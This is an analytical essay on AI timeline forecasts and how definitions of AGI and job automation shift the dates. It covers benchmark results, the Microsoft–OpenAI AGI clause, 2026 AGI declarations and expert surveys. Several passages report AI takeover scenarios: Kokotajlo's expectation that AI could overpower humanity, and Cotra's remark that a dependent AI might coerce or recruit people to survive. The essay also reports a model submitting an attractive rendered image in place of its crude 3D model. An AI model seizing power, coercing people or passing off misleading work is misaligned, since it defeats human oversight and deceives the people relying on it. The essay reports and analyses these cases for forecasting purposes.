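Forecasters sometimes count tasks instead of jobs, and the two counts can differ widely. Suppose an insurance claims handler works from home and spends equal time on ten tasks. AI can do nine of them, including reading claims, checking policies and writing letters, but it can't negotiate with an angry customer over the phone. The job would not count as automated, even though AI can do 90% of its tasks.

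Across a whole economy, the result depends on where the tasks that AI can't do are located. If every job has ten equal tasks, the share of jobs that AI can do completely is:

| Share of tasks AI can do | If the missing tasks are spread as widely as possible | If they fall at random | If they are concentrated in as few jobs as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
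| 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

AI would need to do 99.9% of tasks to be certain of automating 99% of jobs. Real jobs probably fall between the last two columns, because the same weakness tends to affect many tasks in the same job. For example, an AI that can't handle difficult phone calls would fail at call center work but do well at bookkeeping.

Counting automated jobs can also make the effects on workers look further away than they are. Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of the work of ten claims handlers, leaving only the negotiations, and one handler takes over all of those. The other nine could lose their jobs even though AI can't do all of any one job. This wouldn't happen if cheaper claims handling led to ten times as much of it, or if only a handler who had worked on a claim could negotiate it.

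### Testing AI on whole projects

Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index because tests of single tasks had become a poor guide to automation. In their account, AI did nearly as well as people on GDPval, OpenAI's test of common professional tasks, while it could complete almost none of the projects in their index.

The researchers hired 358 experienced freelancers through the website Upwork, collected 550 pieces of past work and kept 240 projects after filtering. Each project has the client's instructions, the files needed to do the work, and the version a professional delivered. The projects cover subjects including architecture, animation, audio editing, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. Three people compare each AI's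 work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Some agents produced videos of eight seconds instead of eight minutes, or drawings of a house that changed from one view to the next. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results, which Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates to July 2026:

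| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects. With so few projects, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. *Can AI agents replace freelancers?* (Yanakiev, 2026) found that 15.8% was still the top score on the leaderboard on September 7. The July tests predate the release of Astra, so the best available AI can probably do more.

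The growth reflects more generous testing as well as better models. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives the original budget as $30 per project. By July the testers allowed $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, gave them up to 24 hours, and added a second AI that criticized the first one's work until it improved. These changes are a reasonable way to give an AI a fair chance, but the larger budget makes the missing cost limit more important. An AI that spends close to $150 on a project at the median price of $200 saves the client little.

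If the odds of passing kept doubling about every three months, as they did between October and July, AI would pass on 90% of projects in late 2027 and on 99% in the second half of 2028. This projection has a weak basis, since it rests on two data points and the test changed. Reaching 99% on the index also wouldn't be the same as reaching the 2023 milestone. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but they point out that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole digital profession. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team, which are both routine in remote jobs.

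The index may also understate what AI can do in other remote jobs. It contains a lot of visual and audio work, which AI still does badly, and it leaves out back-end software development because the judges couldn't easily assess it. Kokotajlo's early date rests largely on AI's progress in software. The share of remote jobs AI can do could therefore be higher or lower than the automation rate.

A long time horizon in coding isn't enough to forecast when AI will be able to do remote work in general. Forecasts based on time horizons assume that long tasks are harder for AI than short ones, but on the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay level or rise slightly as projects get longer. AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it fails at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

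Replacing human graders with a cheaper AI judge would have made the results look much better. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and tuned it on older models until its total matched the human graders' total. The judge then passed Opus 4.8 on 18.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for human graders. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, although its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software, which AI isn't yet good at operating.

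### The work outside the milestone

The remote-jobs milestone leaves out physical work, which makes up a large share of working hours. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, and that the tasks they can perform make up 34% of working hours. If the three-quarters refers to working time, physical tasks take up about 45% of all hours, leaving at most 55% for fully remotable jobs. The real share must be well below 55%, because many of the remaining hours belong to jobs that are partly physical, such as the time a nurse spends updating patient records at the hospital.

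Other work could be automated long after remote work. Anthropic finds that robots are currently cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and that if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, this share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Past prices may be a poor guide if AI designs better robots and factories, but that would be a second development, and a forecaster who expects it soon after the automation of remote work needs to give a reason.

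The milestone leaves out many jobs that require a person's physical presence, but it's less clear how it treats remote work that depends on trust. Some clients of online therapists and tutors want a human being, and laws could reserve other remote roles for people, such as deciding certain appeals. AI might do the work in all these jobs as well as a person without being "able to replace" the person. If such jobs make up more than 1% of remote work and replacement includes being accepted, the milestone can't arrive until customers or laws change, however capable AI becomes. If replacement depends only on the quality of the work, these jobs cause no delay.

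### Fifteen forecasts on one scale

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* uses a slightly different milestone that doesn't refer to remote jobs. It puts 15 forecasts on one chart, including those of Kokotajlo, Cotra, Erdil, Amodei, Hassabis and the Metaculus community, and compares them at four points between 2023 and April 2026. The title refers to AI that *automates* *all* cognitive labor, but the stated definition requires only that *most* purely cognitive labor be *automatable*, at better quality, speed and cost than humans. A reader who sees only the title will therefore attach the dates to a harder milestone.

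FutureSearch concedes that the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters. Hassabis requires physical skill and the ability to produce a new theory of physics, which is far beyond most cognitive labor. If the chart shows his date for AGI, his date for FutureSearch's milestone should be earlier. The stronger Metaculus question is also harder than the shared milestone because it includes robotics, as is Kokotajlo's TED-AI, which has to match top experts at virtually everything cognitive. In all three cases, the conversion makes the shared milestone look later than the forecasters believe, while critics allege that it makes the milestone look earlier. It could make the milestone look too early for anyone whose own definition doesn't require AI to be cheaper than people.

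The conversion distorts comparisons of one person's forecasts over time less. If Hassabis always uses the same strict definition, his date may always be too late, but the chart still shows whether he moved it. Most people moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several, including Kokotajlo, Amodei and Metaculus, moved them later during 2025, and everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. Even these comparisons fail when someone changes milestone. In 2023, Kokotajlo gave a date for automating 99% of remote jobs, but by 2026 his published medians were for AI Futures Project milestones such as Automated Coder and TED-AI.

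### How far the critics are right

The 2023 debate is a poor example of choosing an easy target. Habryka thought his milestone was relatively hard, and warned that most people would probably put it further off than whatever they meant by their "timelines". Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred "a weaker endpoint", for sociological reasons she disagreed with. She thought that having all three answer the same question removed much of this influence, though removing it completely was hard. On that shared question, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 and Erdil's was in the 2060s, so the milestone alone can't explain Kokotajlo's early date.

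People who cite such dates have worded the milestone more loosely than the debaters did. They have changed "99% of current fully remote jobs" to "remotable jobs", "complete automation" and "most purely cognitive labor", which sometimes makes the milestone harder to meet and sometimes easier. Anyone who compares these dates without checking the wording could think a forecaster had changed their mind when only the definition had changed.

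Forecasters who leave out physical work still warn of enormous consequences because they expect the first dangerous effects to come from cognitive work. Soon after the debate, Kokotajlo said he expected AI to become able first to do 99% of remote tasks, then to overpower humanity, and only afterward to do 99% of all tasks, including physical ones. He thought these steps might all happen within a year. He argued that an AI would need to be very good at research and planning to seize power, but wouldn't need robots that could do every manual job.

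Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives numbers for a similar argument. Its "superhuman gap" starts when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and ends when AI clearly outthinks the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. The post gives a 25% chance that the gap is under one year, 50% under four years and 75% under ten. It expects human-level AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy, so in most of the futures it considers, superhuman AI exists before companies have finished adopting human-level AI, and anyone waiting to see remote workers replaced would be waiting too long.

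This reply holds for consequences that come from software, such as AI taking over research, cyberattacks or the loss of office jobs. It doesn't support claims about all work or the whole economy. In the simplified version of Korinek and colleagues' growth model, free AI labor in every remotable job would multiply output by less than five, even if those jobs filled the maximum 55% of working hours. Output would still depend on physical work done by people.

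Erdil's own dates suggest that some forecasters expect little time between an AI ability and its economic effect. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, from April 2025, gives his median for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060. A few months earlier, he had put the complete automation of remotable jobs about 30 years away, or around 2055. The two dates are therefore at most about five years apart, although he is among the forecasters who expect AI to take longest.

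## "Human-level generality", loosened by some and tightened by others

Forecasters who use a list of existing jobs as their milestone don't have to define general intelligence, but those who forecast AGI do. Definitions of AGI differ in which abilities they require and how good an AI has to be at each one. Companies can announce AGI sooner by relaxing either requirement, while skeptics can push the date back by tightening either.

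### What strict definitions add

Strict definitions usually add one or more of six requirements:

| Requirement | Where it appears | A system that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | A chess program |
| Reliability | Marcus's definition | A legal assistant that occasionally invents a court case |
| Learning on the job | Patel's milestone | An assistant that makes the same mistakes in its sixth month as in its first week |
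| Handling novelty | François Chollet's view of intelligence | A model that does well only on problems like those in its training data |
| Physical work | Hassabis's definition | An AI that can design a house but not build one |
| Independence from people | Cotra's self-sufficient AI | An AI that shuts down when nobody maintains the power stations |

Adding a requirement can delay a forecast date but never bring it forward, by the nesting rule. The delay is large if AI gains the required ability long after the others.

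OpenAI's charter mentions only autonomy and outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". That bar is higher than it looks, because valuable work includes physical jobs such as nursing and construction, and few employers would rate an unreliable worker above a reliable one. The charter is also hard to apply because, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, it leaves open which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, and at what cost.

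Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, a framework from 2023, replaces a single threshold for AGI with several levels. It rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. A general system can be "emerging", "competent" (at least as good as half of skilled adults), "expert", "virtuoso" or "superhuman". Autonomy is rated on another scale and isn't a condition of AGI. The researchers rated the leading language models of the time "emerging", and thought that most earlier ideas of AGI matched "competent", which no public system had reached. A forecast of "AGI" therefore means little under this framework unless it names a level. The framework also describes what a good test would look like but doesn't supply one, so people can't use it to settle a dispute by testing a system.

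*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper tests for this by scoring ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, each worth a tenth of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities based on a century of psychological testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

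The date of AGI under this definition depends on the last of the ten abilities to reach the required level, so extrapolating these percentages would give a poor forecast. The two models came out 29 months apart, and at the same pace the score would reach 100% in early 2029. That projection rests on only two points, and the total can hide a missing ability. With equal weights, an AI that couldn't store any new memories could still score 90%, and long-term memory storage was one of the areas where the 2025 models were severely deficient.

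Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for, rather than how well it does tasks. A model that had practiced every known profession could therefore be very useful without being very intelligent. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, takes a similar view and thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the entire internet. Efficient learning matters for forecasts of AI's effects because some fields have little data. An AI that needs a million examples could master programming long before it mastered a rare kind of surgery.

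### AI that no longer needs people

Cotra's milestone requires more physical work and independence than the other five. She proposed it after commentators began saying that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. She disagreed, because AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, but she didn't think the argument was worth having. She thought the term "AGI" "practically begs to be watered down" and suggested forecasting a *self-sufficient AI population* instead, meaning AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

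At a minimum, the AIs would have to repair the machines they run on. To keep growing, they would also need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips, build power stations, and eventually invent replacements for whatever ran short. Unlike most definitions of AGI, this one depends on deployment as well as capability. An AI able to run a power station wouldn't count if people still ran all the power stations. Cotra sees this as an advantage because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to. Anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

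Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in a debate with her, gives it less than a 10% chance of existing within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years away, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he visited a company that made sidewalk delivery robots and thought the robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He thinks a humanoid robot that could do most human work would need better hands than any robot has now and would have to run for years without expensive repairs. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. If so, progress in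 AI would make the existing robots much more useful.

The two also differ on how many robots are needed. Cotra thinks a reasonably large AI civilization would need millions of bodies, while Lee speaks of 100 million to a billion robots. If manufacturers build 10,000 humanoids in a year, a figure Cotra uses, and double production every year, they will have built about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after thirteen and a billion after seventeen. Cotra's number fits her ten-year date. But even Lee's number would take far less than fifty years at that pace, so most of the gap between their forecasts must have another cause. Lee doesn't think the doubling has really begun, because he thinks nobody has a good prototype and expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from one to mass use.

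Lee adds that AI may not know enough to take over. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the skill is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that work because it is profitable, and that more intelligent AIs will be better at learning by trial and error. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines, which Lee considers less likely.

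Lee and Cotra both expect easier versions of the milestone to come earlier. Lee thinks AI could run a society a decade or more before robots could replace people, if tens of millions of humans wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to track that number as it falls. Once it is down to thousands, an AI might need to coerce or recruit only a few people to survive.

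Cotra has fairly early dates even though she chose a late milestone, AI self-sufficiency, which is the reverse of what critics accuse forecasters of doing. She chose it partly because AIs that depended on people couldn't kill everyone without destroying themselves. She acknowledges that AI could take over the world while still relying on human labor, so precautions against takeover would come too late if people waited for self-sufficiency.

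### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

If a company has ever loosened the definition of AGI for its own benefit, it most likely did so in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the terms that began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' announcements.

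The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's wording is nearly the same but uses the plural "systems". Read literally, the contract is stricter because it requires a single system to outperform humans at most of this work, while many narrow systems could jointly satisfy the charter, which was Marcus's complaint about it. The drafters may not have intended the difference.

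The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, though some summaries treat it as the whole definition. If it was an addition, the agreement made the definition harder to meet. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the added condition could have delayed contractual AGI by many years.

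The companies' interests fit this reading. A definition that was hard to meet protected Microsoft by keeping OpenAI's obligations in place for longer, so a condition about investors' profits looks more like a safeguard for investors than a way to announce AGI early. By 2025 the two companies were openly at odds. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* summarizes reports that OpenAI executives believed they were close to declaring AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-proclaimed AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

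Microsoft and OpenAI settled the dispute in October 2025 by agreeing that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for not disclosing the panel's members or criteria, without which outsiders could not have checked its verdict. In February 2026, a joint statement confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

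Two months later the clause lost its force. On April 27, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's license was no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison concluded that the clause was dead, but Aguilera Briones notes that no public document says whether the panel still has any role. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later told reporters that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, which supports Willison's reading.

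The contract is therefore weak evidence that the definition was loosened. Its wording began at least as strict as the charter's, the reported profit condition probably made it stricter, and the panel took the final decision away from OpenAI. But by the time OpenAI's leaders began to describe AGI as already here, they did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

### The declarations of September 2026

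OpenAI released Astra on September 3, a little over four months after it changed the contract. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes another account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

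OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argued in an interview with the investment firm a16z that models like Astra had crossed the threshold because they could work on their own for long periods and operate a computer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026). The article also lists the two conditions in OpenAI's charter: a system must carry out fairly complete chains of work by itself and outperform humans in most economic activity.

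Brockman's reasons concern autonomy, which is only the first condition, and the evidence on the second is much less favorable. In October, OpenAI's agents still couldn't complete more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Physical work makes the second condition even harder to meet. If it takes up about 45% of working hours, an AI that can't do it must outperform people in more than 90% of the remaining hours to reach half of the total. The required share would be lower if "economically valuable" were measured by wages, since desk work tends to pay more, but the AI would still have to outperform people at most kinds of desk work, not just be able to do them.

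These remarks are a better example of loosening than anything in the contract. OpenAI's charter hasn't changed, but the company's president announced an AGI era on grounds that cover half of the charter's definition. He did present this as a personal view, and Fried noted that it was not yet clear how well Astra would do advanced real-world tasks without critical errors. According to The Decoder, Altman had already called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of an automated AI researcher and said they would "define what that means" when the time came, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. A more specific goal answers the complaint about vagueness only if the company defines it before announcing success.

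Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was less guarded. On September 6 he wrote on X that AGI had arrived and that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had deleted an earlier version of the post that said 300,000. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) adds that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

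It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that in March he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. That claim drops the requirement of breadth, so a chess computer would have met its standard in 1997.

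Some disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is unavoidable, even among people with no financial stake in the answer. Ord compares AGI to a cloud, and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving similarly compares it to a region with vague borders, whose name helps a distant driver choose a road but doesn't fix exactly where the trip ends. This vagueness could lead two honest people to judge Astra differently, but it doesn't explain Huang's announcements, since anyone who thought AGI had arrived in March had no reason to announce its arrival again in September.

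### When the bar goes up

Skeptics have changed the standard too, usually by raising it, as they did after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. The Turing test was the best-known benchmark for decades, yet GPT-4.5's clear pass in 2025 barely made the news, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that once a machine acquires an ability, people downgrade it to a mere mechanical skill to keep humanity special.

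People who gave up on chess as a sign of intelligence may have raised their standards, as Hofstadter suggests, or they may have learned that chess was a poor sign of what they cared about. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion without being able to do anything else, which disproved the reasonable assumption that this would take broad intelligence. If that is why people gave up on chess, their definition of intelligence stayed the same and only their test for it changed. The same goes for the Turing test if a model that passes it can't hold down an ordinary job.

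If tests keep turning out to be easier than the abilities they stand for, a forecaster who dates AGI to when a machine passes the next test will probably be too early again. But a skeptic who rejects every new test without saying what would be adequate has a definition that no machine can meet.

A stronger objection is that many definitions of "human-level" AI would exclude nearly all humans. The LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that "anything a human can do" sounds like ordinary ability but requires the combined talents of every genius. Under such a definition, AGI sounds like a human-level milestone but seems far off because AI can't do things that almost no human can do. Hassabis's definition, which requires a new theory of physics, is an example.

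A definition of human-level generality can exclude most people even if it sounds like a description of the average person. Suppose it requires at least median ability in each of ten areas, so that strengths in some can't make up for weaknesses in others. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would qualify. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but even if the abilities follow a normal distribution and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven qualifies.

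The post proposes graded names. "Baby AGI" can solve new problems at a level well within the human range, "weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person, and "strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer. Anything that matches the best humans at everything would count as superintelligence. One commenter objected that the weakest grade has little to do with the dangers people have discussed under the name AGI for years, so readers would attach those dangers to the wrong system. The post's author replied that the classic warnings, including *AI 2027*, mostly concern superintelligence. Another commenter attributed the confusion to the uneven abilities of language models, saying people had wrongly assumed that a machine able to do as much as these models can would also be able to do everything else a person does on a computer. That commenter suggested defining AGI as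 the ability to do any computer task as well as a median person with a month of training.

An AI that works as well as an average accountant is enough to threaten accountants' jobs, but an AI that transforms physics presumably has to be better than an average physicist. The post's complaint is strongest against people who use the higher standard to reassure the public about job losses.

### One claim under six definitions

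Aguilera Briones tested one claim against competing definitions of AGI to see how much the verdict depends on the definition. The claim is that generative AI already amounts to AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones reconstructed it from arguments common between 2023 and 2025, and judged it on published evidence from 2024 and 2025. The definitions fall into five families according to what they count as an achievement, plus a position that rejects any threshold.

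| What the definition counts | Main example | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a set of tasks | The popular claim itself | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing human labor | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces labor broadly |
| Position on a scale of depth and breadth | Levels of AGI | No, only "emerging" |
| Matching an educated adult's full range of abilities | Hendrycks and co-authors | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
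| Efficiency at learning new tasks | Chollet's ARC-AGI | No, with a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Nothing, since intelligence depends on values | Critics of the term | No verdict |

The popular claim and the definition by Hendrycks and co-authors both compare AI to a "well-educated adult", but they give opposite answers about the same systems because the claim requires AI to beat that adult on many tasks, while the definition requires AI to match the adult in every area. Someone who hears "better than an educated adult" can easily assume that AI has met the second standard when the speaker has shown only that it meets the first.

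Aguilera Briones acknowledges that the exercise has limits. One person chose the definitions, grouped them, wrote the criteria and applied them, and nobody has checked whether other judges would reach the same verdicts. The evidence is also out of date. Astra has since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3, the next version of the puzzles, although the scores aren't directly comparable because the puzzles changed. The "no" under Chollet's family of definitions is therefore probably the verdict that most needs rechecking. Repeating the exercise might produce more yeses, but there is no reason to expect all the definitions to agree.

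Aguilera Briones judges definitions by whether independent evaluators could use them to settle a public dispute, but notes that a forecaster wants a milestone that follows a measurable trend, even if it would make a poor legal standard. Someone in charge of safety might want one that triggers early, even if it causes some false alarms. These purposes give people honest reasons to prefer an easy definition. Aguilera Briones also asks of every definition who wrote it, who benefits from the verdict and who may change it, without assuming that an interested party is wrong.

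### A demanding bar with an early date

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" is early even though its definition is demanding, so easy definitions can't fully explain early forecasts. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science and technology office that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei's fuller description includes proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and directing experiments remotely. This definition requires far more intellectual ability than the charter's, although it leaves out physical work except what an AI can arrange through a computer.

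Redwood Research tried in late 2025 to turn the description into something that could turn out false. By its reading, powerful AI would be able to do three things:

- advance AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would
- do virtually all the remote scientific work of any given company or laboratory in most fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

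The forecast doesn't require enough computing power to do all of this at once. Redwood Research will consider the forecast wrong if AI plainly can't do these things by the start of July 2027. Redwood expects the test of AI research to be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies. Outsiders may not see the best models until later.

Anthropic also left its probability unclear. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, while "could" and "pretty well on track" suggest less. Redwood Research assumed Anthropic meant about 50% and put its own estimate at 6%. Because a 50% forecast fails half the time, a miss would be only 1.9 times as likely under Redwood Research's estimate as under Anthropic's. A hit would be about 8 times as likely under Anthropic's. A miss should therefore lower confidence in Anthropic's forecasting a little, while a hit would be strong evidence in its favor.

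To avoid waiting until 2027, Redwood Research worked backward from the forecast to what it implied for 2026, mainly by compressing the schedule of *AI 2027*:

| Date | What AI should be able to do if the forecast is on track |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Usually complete engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take two weeks, and make engineers almost 3 times as fast |
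| September 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take many months, and make engineers about 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering |
| March 2027 | Meet the description of powerful AI |

These are tasks chosen at random from the work inside an AI company, measured by how long they would take a capable engineer new to the problem. Publicly reported progress in 2026 falls well short of this schedule. OpenAI's 46% success rate in October was for tasks of two to four hours, not many months. That result may not carry over to Anthropic, where METR found that progress had sped up sharply, but even the AI Futures Project's November forecast puts AI that could replace the best researchers in 2027, not 2026. AI has come closest to the schedule on software that is easy to check. The schedule predicted that AI would finish huge projects of that kind by about October or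 November, and Redwood Research has since reported that AI can often do so.

Anthropic forecast a demanding milestone, and if the forecast fails, it will be because AI progressed more slowly than the company expected. Critics could still accuse Anthropic of loosening its definition if it announced next year that it had meant some weaker system by "powerful AI". Redwood Research's three conditions would make that harder, but Anthropic has not adopted them.

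## How far dates move when the bar is raised

Anthropic's forecast gives an early date for a hard milestone, but it can't show how much the date depends on the milestone, because Anthropic didn't also date an easier one. Measuring that requires asking comparable people about two milestones at the same time. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has done this repeatedly since 2016, and its surveys found the 69-year gap between the forecast dates for two similar-sounding milestones.

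### The AI Impacts survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. The 2,778 researchers who replied were 15% of those with working email addresses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts asked some respondents about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) and others about *full automation of labor* (FAOL).

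| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Every occupation is "fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines that do it better than human workers and at lower cost |
| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% date in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
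| 50% date in the 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

The gap between the two median dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gave, then averaged the curves, so "50% by 2047" describes the average curve, not any one researcher's answer.

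These are quick judgments by people who mostly don't study the question. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. According to the introduction to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the whole questionnaire takes about 15 minutes. In her *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace defends the sample by pointing out that AI Impacts kept the invitation vague and that 95% of those who started finished. She also advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

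The answers are also old. Grace wrote in October 2025 that AI Impacts had run another round in 2024, with results "coming soon", but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues treated the 2023 round as the most recent. Some of its forecasts have already failed badly. Respondents put the solution of a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, around 2050. According to the AGI Society's 2026 review of AGI claims, OpenAI has announced that one of its models produced a proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI used Astra to verify the proof.

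### The harder definition has the earlier date

Respondents dated FAOL 69 years later than HLMI, although FAOL is, if anything, the easier milestone. Jobs are made of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. By the nesting rule, FAOL should then arrive no later than HLMI. It could arrive earlier, because some tasks, such as playing a board game for fun, aren't part of anyone's job. So the definitions don't support the view of some people that the 69 years are the extra time AI will need to meet a stricter standard.

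The same reversal appears in forecasts for a single occupation. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The median respondent to the other question gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do *every* task by the same year. Machines that can do every task can also do AI research, so the first probability should be at least as high as the second.

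Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. Half the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed periods. The medians were:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
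| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

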